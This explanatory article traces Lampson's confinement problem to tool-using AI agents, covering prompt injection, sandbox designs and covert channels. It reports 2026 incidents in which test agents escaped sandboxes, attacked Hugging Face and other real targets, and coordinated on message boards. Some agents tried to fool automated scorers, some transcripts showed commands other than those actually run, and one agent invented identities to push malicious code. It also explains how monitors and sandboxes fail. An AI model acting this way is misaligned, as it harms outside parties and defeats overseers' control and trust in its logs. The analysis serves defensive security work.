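# Can AI agents be confined when people must read their outputs?

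## What confinement means, and what a tool-using agent is

In computer security, confinement means running a program so that it can send information only to those its caller allows. The term dates from 1973, when many customers shared one large computer and a company might run its payroll through a program that someone else had written and still owned. The program had to read the payroll data to do its job, so confining it meant preventing it from passing that data to its owner.

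The problem has come back with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line. An agent reads its user's private data, reads text written by strangers, and can send information out. Cutting off its output would stop the leaks, but it would also make the agent useless, because nobody would receive its answers. The question is how much of the older theory still applies when the confined program writes prose that people have to read.

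### Lampson's problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes three parties: a customer who has data and wants work done on it, a service, which is the program that does the work, and the owner, who supplies the service and may want the customer's data. Lampson assumed that ordinary access control already worked, so the service could access only the data the customer handed over. The service could still harm the customer by doing its work badly or by passing the data to its owner.

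A customer who receives incorrect output can use it as evidence to demand his money back, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. The output is correct, the bill arrives, and the customer's files look unchanged. Customers therefore cannot learn from experience which services are safe, so the protection has to be in place before the program runs.

A user could refuse to run other people's programs, but *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, explains why few would. A firm that buys a fast sorting program has to let it read the file it sorts, and most organisations can't afford to write every program themselves or thoroughly audit every one they buy.

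Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, however hostile its author, so that it could not leak information. He did not promise that every program would still work while confined.

To show what the standard demands, Lampson listed seven ways a service can leak data. A service with memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends. It can send the owner a message through the operating system, or encode the data in its bill, since the owner must get a copy. Some systems stop one program from writing a file while another is reading it. On such a system, the service can send a signal by holding a file open, even if it may only read that file. Finally, the service can vary how heavily it uses the computer, which changes the performance that other programs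 observe. This signal is faint and noisy, but he pointed out that information theory supplies codes that get a message through reliably however small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

Lampson sorted these into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is something one program can write and another can read, such as a file. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, and the bill is the only one in the list. A covert channel is a path never meant to carry information, and the only one in the list is the effect on system load. Shmatikov's later lecture slides, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, classify file locks, like system load, as covert channels, whereas Lampson had counted them as storage channels.

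Each kind of channel needs a different remedy. An operating system can block a storage channel once its designers have noticed it, but it is hard to notice every kind of storage a system contains. For the open-file signal, Lampson suggested letting the confined program go on reading a private copy, so that the other program could not detect that the file was being read. A legitimate channel is already known, but it can't be closed.

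### The rules of confinement

Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program keep no information from one call to the next. Most systems of the time made this easy to enforce.

If a program keeps no information between calls, total isolation is enough to guarantee confinement. Under this rule, the program makes no calls on any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical" because he counted any transfer of control that the program causes as a call, including transfers to the operating system, which he called the supervisor. Without calls to the supervisor, a service cannot open a file. Even a service that makes no explicit requests causes the supervisor to run whenever the machine fetches a page of memory or divides up processor time, and that is enough to leak information through system load.

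The workable rule is transitivity, which lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or is trusted. A program is trusted if the customer believes it will neither leak his data nor help another program leak it. The supervisor must be trusted because it cannot itself be confined. Security engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Lampson thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible, but he conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of argument, he treated his own examples as the full list.

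Masking deals with the legitimate and covert channels by having the caller, rather than the confined program, determine everything that goes into them. For the bill, this means that the customer sets the price and the service may refuse the job. Lampson observed that industry already bought things this way, with the customer sending a purchase order with a price on it and the vendor accepting or declining. Normally the vendor publishes its rates, and the customer, or an intermediary both sides trust, calculates the price from them.

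The last rule, enforcement, applies masking to covert channels. The supervisor must make the program's visible behaviour match what the caller specified, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. This can add a lot of overhead. Lampson's alternative, which adds less, was to tolerate some leakage and limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

Saltzer and Schroeder called complete confinement in a shared system "very difficult, or perhaps impossible". In one of their examples, a borrowed program leaks information simply by stopping. Its user asks the program's author for help, and the author learns that it stopped. No supervisor can mask this message, because it passes through the user, who is free to talk to anyone.

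### How much a bill can carry

The limit Lampson had in mind is a channel's capacity, the most information it can carry, measured in bits per use or per second. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) gives the formula for a program that produces one output from a secret. If an observer can tell apart N outputs as the secret varies and everything else stays fixed, the capacity is log2(N) bits.

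Suppose that the bill is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023. The service can then produce 1,024 different bills, and

log2(1,024) = 10 bits per bill.

Ten bits can carry very little of a payroll file but most of a four-digit code. With one bill that can take 1,024 values, the owner can narrow the 10,000 possible codes to nine or ten, and a second bill is enough to identify the right one. Because capacity adds up over repeated use, a limit per bill means little without a limit on the number of bills. Coarser prices reduce the capacity of each bill, to at most 4 bits with 16 permitted amounts and 1 bit with two. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form would limit the bill to a few bits or tens of bits.

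Capacity is an upper limit on how much a program can leak, and a program can reach that limit without anyone intending it to. Heusser and Malacaria give the example of a program that takes a secret number from 0 to 15, divides it by four, and outputs the remainder plus one. The output has four possible values, so anyone who sees it learns 2 of the secret's 4 bits.

Rounding the price never reduces the figure to zero. The logarithm is zero only when N is 1, meaning that the output is the same whatever the secret is. Heusser and Malacaria state that this is exactly the case in which the program leaks nothing. For the bill to leak nothing, the service must have no influence on the amount. A flat fee meets this condition, and so does a price that the customer computes under the masking rule. If he computes it from the number of records he submitted, the owner learns that number, but the customer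 chose to reveal it and the service could not add any information.

A channel with a small capacity can also cause serious harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that one bit leaked by an AI agent may be enough to cause most of the harm when that harm depends on a single fact, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan.

### Agents and the text they read

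"Agent" had no settled meaning for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions before settling on a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a design for a safer command line for agents, describes the loop step by step. The model receives the conversation so far and replies with either an answer or a request for a tool call, such as a web search. Ordinary software around the model, usually called the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation, and passes the whole conversation back to the model. The loop continues until the task is done.

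The model only reads and writes text, and the harness turns some of what it writes into actions. At each step the model reads its context, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned. Willison notes that the earlier steps in the context work as short-term memory, and he considers an extra set of tools the most promising way to add long-term memory.

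Nora runs a small firm and uses an email assistant with tools to read her inbox, search her old mail and send messages. Her inbox holds a note from her accountant saying the firm will run out of cash in March, a question from a customer, Tom, about a delivery date, and an enquiry from a stranger. Nora asks the assistant to summarise the inbox and answer Tom. The model issues a tool call to read the inbox, and the harness fetches the messages and adds them to the context. The model then writes the summary and issues a call to send Tom a reply, which the harness carries out. The accountant's note and the stranger's enquiry are both in the context while the model writes the reply to Tom.

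Now suppose that the stranger's enquiry includes a sentence telling the assistant to forward the accountant's note to the stranger. If the model complies, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, meaning that text the agent read has made it follow someone other than its user. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes almost the same case, in which a stranger's order to forward files lands in the same context as the user's command to summarise an inbox. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), calls this the indirect form, in which the attacker supplies material that the agent processes. In the direct form, the attacker types to the agent. The survey's examples include EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft Copilot in mid-2025 that let an incoming email make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

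Older software had a similar weakness, and programmers largely fixed it. An attacker could type database commands into a web form and the database would run them, until developers adopted queries that keep commands and data apart. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the same fix may never be available for language models. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks which parts are instructions and which are data. Developers can train it to favour the user's instructions, but this training doesn't enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

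In December 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, Fortune (2025) reported. The company's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) added that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation of people. Models have since become much harder to fool. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts at Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and they failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. These gains help anyone using an agent today, but the tests measure how often attackers fool a model, whereas Lampson asked what a program could still leak in the worst case.

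### Where an agent departs from Lampson's service

Many of the roles in the original confinement problem carry over to the agent. Nora is the customer, and the model in its harness is the service. Her mail provider's software is a tool that the service calls, so by transitivity Nora must either trust it or ensure that it is confined too. The stranger replaces the service's owner as the outsider who gains from a leak. The reply to Tom replaces the bill as the output that has to be sent out.

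Lampson's description fits Nora's assistant least well in the role of the owner. Lampson's service was suspect because its owner might have built it to leak. The stranger did not build Nora's assistant and has never had access to it. The company that built the model may well receive all of her mail routinely, if the model runs on its machines, and she has to trust the company or go without the assistant. Kim and colleagues accordingly treat the model and its instructions as trusted and the adversary as an outsider. In their account, he cannot see what passes between the harness and the model, but he can observe some effects of tool calls, such as a request that reaches his own web server, and he can write some of what the tools return.

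An accident at the time-sharing company Tymshare, which Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy*, is a better comparison for the misled assistant. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Nobody had built the compiler to do damage. Hardy explains that it held one authority from the company and another from the user, and had no way to keep them apart. His remedy was to have the program name the authority it was using each time it acted. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no equivalent remedy for it. Inspecting the service beforehand might have exposed a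 dishonest program in 1973, but it is not enough for an assistant that goes wrong only when a certain email arrives.

Two of Lampson's rules also fit agents badly. The rule against memory is hard to apply because an agent needs its context to complete a task, and a product that remembers its user between tasks breaks the rule outright. The masking rule fits even worse. To follow it, Nora could dictate the reply to Tom word for word, but then she would have no use for the assistant. If she lets the assistant choose the words freely, a hundred-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024 words can carry up to 1,000 bits, as much as a hundred of the bills above.

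### Three aims under one name

Lampson was concerned only with secrets getting out. People who talk about confining an agent often have other aims too, and a measure that achieves one aim may not help with the others.

Keeping secrets from outsiders is a matter of confidentiality, which means controlling who may learn a piece of data. Keeping outsiders from steering the agent is part of integrity, which means controlling who may have influenced the data. Shmatikov's slides define both strictly: a computation should not improperly release information, however it uses that information, and nobody should update information based on anything less trustworthy. The third aim is to limit the agent's actions, so that it cannot, for example, delete files or spend money. The textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science* uses confinement in this third sense in *Chapter 17. Confinement Problem*, which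 widens Lampson's problem to stopping programs from taking any disallowed action. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and services a program can reach, mainly serves this third aim.

If Nora's assistant couldn't send anything, the stranger couldn't get the accountant's note from it, but the stranger's text could still slant the summary she reads. If the assistant read no mail from strangers, no outsider could steer it, but it might still mention the cash shortage in the reply to Tom by mistake. Limiting an agent's actions can also fail to protect secrets. *MATRA* (2026), a study of the attack surface of an agent system called OpenClaw, found that customer records could still leak after the sandbox's network access was cut off, because the agent's permitted messaging tool ran outside the sandbox.

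Confidentiality depends on who reads the output. Under Lampson's definition, a confined program may send anything to its caller, so the summary on Nora's screen can repeat the accountant's note without leaking it. Repeating the note in the message to Tom would be a leak. Kim and colleagues make this precise by labelling each piece of data with the set of people who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces may go only to people in both sets. Nora and the accountant may read the note, and Nora and Tom may read Tom's question, so only Nora may read a text that draws on both. The assistant has read both by the time it writes to Tom, so it may not send him the reply unless someone can show that the note had no effect on the reply or decides to release it anyway.

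## What a sandbox guarantees, and how sandboxes failed in 2026

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach without using those labels, and the limits stay the same whatever the agent has read and whatever its model writes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents under test had taken hostile action against real organisations or people over the internet. All three had put the agents in isolated environments. Whether the sandboxes themselves failed, or only the people who set them up, depends on what a sandbox guarantees.

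### The guarantee and its premises

A sandbox guarantees that an agent can have only permitted effects on the outside world, provided that every effect passes through a fixed set of checkpoints and that the checking code and the machine it runs on work correctly. Whoever runs the agent writes a policy that defines what is permitted, such as which folders the agent may write to and which addresses it may contact.

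The condition about checkpoints, called complete mediation, fails if even one path to the outside is unchecked. The condition about correctness concerns the trusted computing base, which for a sandbox includes the checking code, the isolation layer that stops the agent from bypassing that code, and the host machine. Security engineers call the ideal checker a reference monitor. It runs on every operation, the program it monitors cannot tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to validate.

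Complete mediation is hard to maintain with agents. Many defences run inside the harness and inspect each tool call. If a tool runs programs, the model can write a script and have the harness run it. The script's file and network operations are not tool calls, so these defences don't inspect them. The OpenClaw agent whose messaging tool ran outside its sandbox had the same kind of gap.

To close that gap, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, put the checks at the edge of the machine. Their system runs the whole agent, with its tools, its memory and any scripts it writes, inside a small virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. An effect can leave only as a file operation, a network request or a message to the user. The monitor sits outside the virtual machine and records each crossing as an event

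e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v),

where ch is the channel, dir the direction, op the operation, obj the outside file or address, and v the content. A tool call and a script that send the same request produce the same event, so the monitor needs no knowledge of how the agent works inside.

For each outgoing file operation or network request, the monitor uses all the events so far to decide whether to release, refuse or defer the effect. Outsiders can observe an effect only after its release. This guarantees that every effect that leaves has passed the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes observable outside. Hempel and colleagues call this confinement, but it is weaker than what Lampson meant by the word. Kairos ensures only that a leak must pass through the monitor, which may still release it.

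Deferral is meant for attacks whose first step looks like ordinary work. In one of the paper's examples, an agent follows a stranger's guide to setting up a project. One step in the guide installs a small script that will run automatically later, as many legitimate projects do. Kairos lets the agent continue working on a private copy of the files. When the script tries to send out a secret key, the monitor blocks the transmission, and a reviewer (a second language model or a person) uses that evidence to discard the script.

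On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material agents read, attacks succeeded in 47.0% of cases without Kairos and in 2.7% with it. With Kairos, the agent still completed 85.1% of its harmless tasks. A stricter version, which refused everything it could not verify against the policy, was about as secure but completed only 42.7%. Both results assume an agent that may follow planted instructions but does not recode data to hide where it came from. Against an agent that does recode data, Hempel and colleagues claim only the three guarantees above.

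Those guarantees also hold only if the monitored channels are the only ones, the host and the monitor work correctly, and the company that runs the model does not collude with the attacker. The last condition matters because the agent sends its context to that company over a connection that Kairos treats as internal. The paper also leaves out escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels such as timing, and any harm that the text of the agent's answer does by itself. Kairos therefore never holds back what the agent tells its user, so its guarantees do not cover the main output of an agent whose answers people must read.

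### What a permitted address permits

Even if both premises hold, the guarantee is only as good as the policy. The usual network policy is an allow-list, which names the addresses a program may contact and blocks the rest. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) calls such lists "necessary but not sufficient".

Sandlock is a sandbox for the commands that coding agents run on a developer's own computer. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces rules the developer can set in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A small supervisor program makes the decisions that depend on what happens during the run, such as whether a program may contact a particular address. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command, and it followed the policy in all ten checks of what it should allow and block. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel, the supervisor and the software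 running the agent are sound. They recommend a virtual machine instead for running hostile programs from several customers on one machine.

Many services can share one address. Wang and Zheng point out that a program allowed to call a model provider may therefore be able to reach something an attacker controls at the same address. To prevent this, Sandlock can also check the type of request, the host name and the path. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the program accepts a certificate that lets the sandbox read what it sends.

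Finer rules don't remove the problem. Suppose Nora runs her email assistant in a sandbox that can contact only her mail provider. The assistant can no longer reach the stranger's server, but it can still email the accountant's note to the stranger, because the mail provider delivers to anyone. If she also restricts the recipients to existing customers, the assistant can't email the stranger, but it can still mention the cash shortage in its reply to Tom.

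Agents also use services in ways that nobody planned. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude used ordinary public web services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. These had minimal real-world impact, but they show an agent treating a restriction as something to work around during routine use.

Splitting a task into stages with different permissions helps more. In Sandlock, a developer can give the stage that reads a stranger's text no network access, and keep that text away from the stage that has network access. But some data usually has to pass between stages, and Sandlock does not check its content. If a stranger's text takes over one stage, that stage can still influence what the next one reads.

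### The package service at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent receives a vulnerable program and must produce a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, so it relied on isolation to contain the attacks. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated software environment, with no direct internet connection. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran a package service inside its own network to supply it without the agents having to contact public sources themselves.

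This service became the main way out. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They collected publicly exposed login credentials, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

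The premise that the trusted computing base was sound turned out to be false. The agents could reach the package service and the package service could reach the internet, so the isolation depended on that service as much as on the containers. OpenAI had not confined the package service, so under Lampson's transitivity rule the service had to be trustworthy, and it was not. One of the sandboxes also failed when an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around it on 9 July. OpenAI's separate network controls still kept that agent off the internet until it went through the package service.

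The service also let agents write to one another. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but text that one agent left in the service was visible to the others. Lampson would have called this a storage channel. The first message, on 12 May, asked for a file that an agent's training task required. Posting it didn't require exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login. After OpenAI withdrew that login in July, agents found another place in the service to leave text.

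METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, nobody had designed the package service to keep its users apart, and the minimal permissions for installing software were enough to post. Repairing every flaw in the service would therefore have kept the agents off the internet but left the message board open.

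Tasks that no model has ever solved prompted much of the search. They make up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they had to work. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find the answers, but METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible.

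The two accounts differ more seriously over the records. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. These substitutions were small trials, and the preparations for them remained visible. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. When every other safeguard has failed, investigators need a record that the confined program cannot alter.

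METR's review concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's report. There was so much material that the reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The warning signs began two months before the break-in. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first request to other agents in the package service. |
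| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run that is using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings the service down. Responders find signs of an administrator-level takeover and take it offline. |
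| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and discloses this the next day. |

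OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June and again on 5 July, in that people looked at the right system and found agents misusing it. The weak point was how responders interpreted the findings. The leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that agents were coordinating, and the company restarted the tests after repairing the flaws it knew about. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

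OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment. Its new rules bar high-risk programs from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. The only exception is a store of cached pages for tasks that need it. These programs must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, which they should be unable to reconfigure, and unusual volumes of outgoing data trigger alarms. OpenAI also monitors the agents' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

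### The open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search found three incidents across six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the environment, which belonged to the outside testing firm Irregular, had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed.

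Complete mediation failed here because the agents' traffic could leave by a path that had no check. The false statement in the instructions did not close that path, and it may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the game.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real but continued, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then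 concluded that everything was simulated. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic saw a hopeful pattern because the newest model had behaved best, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both poor operational security and the models' conduct.

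Closer study made the models look worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Researchers then reran the models from points partway through the incidents. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible, and stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and would risk harm to finish a task. It also announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

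### Open internet by design

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on a cybersecurity exercise that it had run 122 times across seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's own systems, and no agent broke out or tried to. In 10 of the runs, however, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

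In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They have found no resulting harm.

Some of these agents also found one another. One posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Agents can leave information for one another on any website that accepts posts, so running them on separate machines isn't enough to isolate them.

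AISI's policy allowed contact with the whole internet, so it permitted all 19 actions, and neither premise of the sandbox's guarantee failed. Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing but, given that, found the attacks entirely unsurprising. According to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), other critics objected to calling the agents "rogue" when their assigned task could easily involve hacking real systems.

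AISI agrees that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules. But agents behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI now plans finer network controls and live monitoring for these exercises, and will require staff to justify internet access each time. It also intends to have METR review the incident.

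### Configuration errors or limits of sandboxing

These failures can all be attributed to bad configuration. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI opened the network deliberately. OpenAI let many agents share one login and one service, and allowed a test to continue after responders had seen agents misusing that service. Engineers have known how to fix such mistakes for decades. The conditional guarantee would be refuted only if a forbidden effect occurred while its premises held, and that did not happen in any of the three cases.

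The opposing argument is that operators cannot establish the premises reliably enough. Complete mediation means that no unchecked path exists, so Lampson's doubt about finding every channel applies here too. Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January, but the company learned of the open connection only in July, after a competitor's accident prompted it to check. Its first search overlooked a set of transcripts. Soundness is even harder to establish because it also covers undiscovered flaws. OpenAI repaired the known flaws in its package service on 5 and 6 July, but agents had found another way out by 8 July.

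Capable agents make both problems worse. A forgotten connection may do no harm for years if the program in the sandbox never tries it, but an agent with an impossible task and many hours will try much of what it can reach, and may well find what its operators overlooked. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

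Better-behaved models would test their sandboxes less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reports that the standard instructions and harness of its coding product can cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by more than 99%. But a company may run tens of thousands of agents at once, so even a low rate could let one get out, and that agent can publish what it finds for the rest. Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated.

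"Configuration error" describes Anthropic's case well, since closing one connection would have prevented it. It describes only part of OpenAI's case, because different settings would have removed the shared login but not the unknown flaws. If agents need outside software during a task, some component must supply it, and that component becomes part of the trusted computing base. At AISI the setting was intentional. Tighter network rules would have prevented most of the damage there, but an agent allowed to contribute to a public project can contribute something malicious, and a sandbox that checks only addresses and operations cannot distinguish that from a legitimate contribution.

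Operators can at least test the premises before relying on them, by trying to reach the outside from within the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Tests need to be repeated because engineers keep changing the systems around a sandbox and can open a gap by accident. OpenAI is therefore building automated tests that regularly use its own models to search for weaknesses. Even when a test finds no way out, there may still be one that a different attempt could find.

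## Covert channels and shared resources

A sandbox can pass every such test and still leak if the confined program shares a computer with a program outside it. In a 1990 note on Multicians, a website about the early time-sharing system Multics, Van Vleck recalls telling a colleague, Bob Mullen, around 1976 that leaks of this kind on Multics were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen came back with two programs running on a large MIT machine under ordinary load. A few seconds after someone typed text into one program, the other printed it, with an occasional X in place of a letter.

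The machine kept recently used pages of data in fast memory and fetched the rest from disk. The sending program either read certain pages of a public file or skipped them. The receiving program then read the same pages and timed each read, because a quick read meant the page was already in memory. Both programs were allowed to read the file and the clock, so neither broke a rule.

### Why anything shared can carry a signal

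Van Vleck concluded that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel. Dynamic sharing uses the machine efficiently by giving each program whatever the others are not using at that moment, so what one program gets depends on what the others do. One program can fill a disk so that another finds no room, or hold a lock or the processor so that another has to wait. The waiting program can use a clock to measure the delay.

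Rules about who may read and write which files do not prevent leaks through shared resources. Millen (1999), in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalls proving that the core of a secure operating system satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, which forbids programs handling secret data from writing to less secret files. But the proof had not ruled out a leak that the system's designer then described to a meeting. A program with access to secrets could use up the disk quota, and a program without access could detect this.

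Covert channels are hard to list, as Lampson warned in 1973, because they are side effects of components doing their normal work. A complete list would have to include everything that one program can change and another can detect, down to the hardware. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, still considered it generally infeasible to identify all covert channels.

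Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, from the early 1980s, made the search for covert channels systematic. In the version described in Purdue's lecture slides, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, the analyst draws a table with a row for each shared resource and a column for each basic operation, and marks whether the operation reads or modifies the resource. If a program with access to secrets can modify something that a program without access can read, there may be a channel. According to Millen, engineers preferred the matrix to automated tools, which reported channels that did not exist and needed formal specifications that programmers disliked writing. But the matrix can reveal a channel only if the analyst included the resource that the channel uses.

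### How the term changed

Lampson distinguished storage channels from covert channels. By 1984, Loepere's Multics bulletin *Covert Channel Analysis* was applying the term "covert channel" to any mechanism through which information may flow between two processes with different authorisations. The US Defense Department's 1985 Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (the Orange Book) defined a covert channel as one that a process could use to violate the system's security policy. It divided covert channels into storage channels and timing channels, which is why later teachers call Lampson's file locks covert channels.

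Millen adds that the outputs Lampson called legitimate are now classed under "information hiding", in which two parties are allowed to communicate but one hides forbidden content in a permitted message. By this usage, a coded hint about the cash shortage in the assistant's reply to Tom is information hiding, while a signal in how long the assistant takes to reply is a covert channel.

The distinction between storage and timing channels has never been settled. The Orange Book defines a storage channel as one that lets a process write something another can read, directly or indirectly, and a timing channel as one that lets a process change the response time another observes. Kemmerer's criteria for a timing channel include a time reference that both processes share.

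The moving arm of a disk is hard to classify as either a storage channel or a timing channel. One program's requests leave the arm in a certain position, which is much like storing a value, but another program detects that position from how quickly, or in what order, the disk serves the second program's requests. Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, argued that some channels have aspects of both kinds. Millen reports that Wray described the disk arm as a timing channel with a storage exploitation, and jokes that it may have been the reverse. The course slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) count the order of accesses as timing, so under their definition a timing channel doesn't need a clock.

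Proctor and Neumann explain that the Orange Book required a search for storage channels in class B2 systems but did not restrict timing channels until the stricter class B3. A developer who classified the disk arm as a timing channel could therefore leave it out of a B2 analysis.

### A clock for each program

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Lipner traced covert channels to the perception of time by the program and its author. His remedy was to give each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. If the clock advances one unit for each step the program executes, it reads 1,000 after 1,000 steps, however long other programs held the processor in between, so the program cannot measure how long it waited.

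People using the system can still time its results with their own clocks, and can infer from a late result that the machine was busy. The Purdue slides give this as the reason it is unclear whether the scheme can work. Hiding the delay from people too would mean delivering results on a schedule that ignores the load, and leaving the machine idle whenever work finished early. Van Vleck similarly thought that the processor's scheduler would have to reserve time slots for secret work and waste any that went unused.

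Lipner judged that Lampson's storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert channel would impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, 2007, *Confinement*). His estimate of the overhead for legitimate channels does not apply to an agent's written answers.

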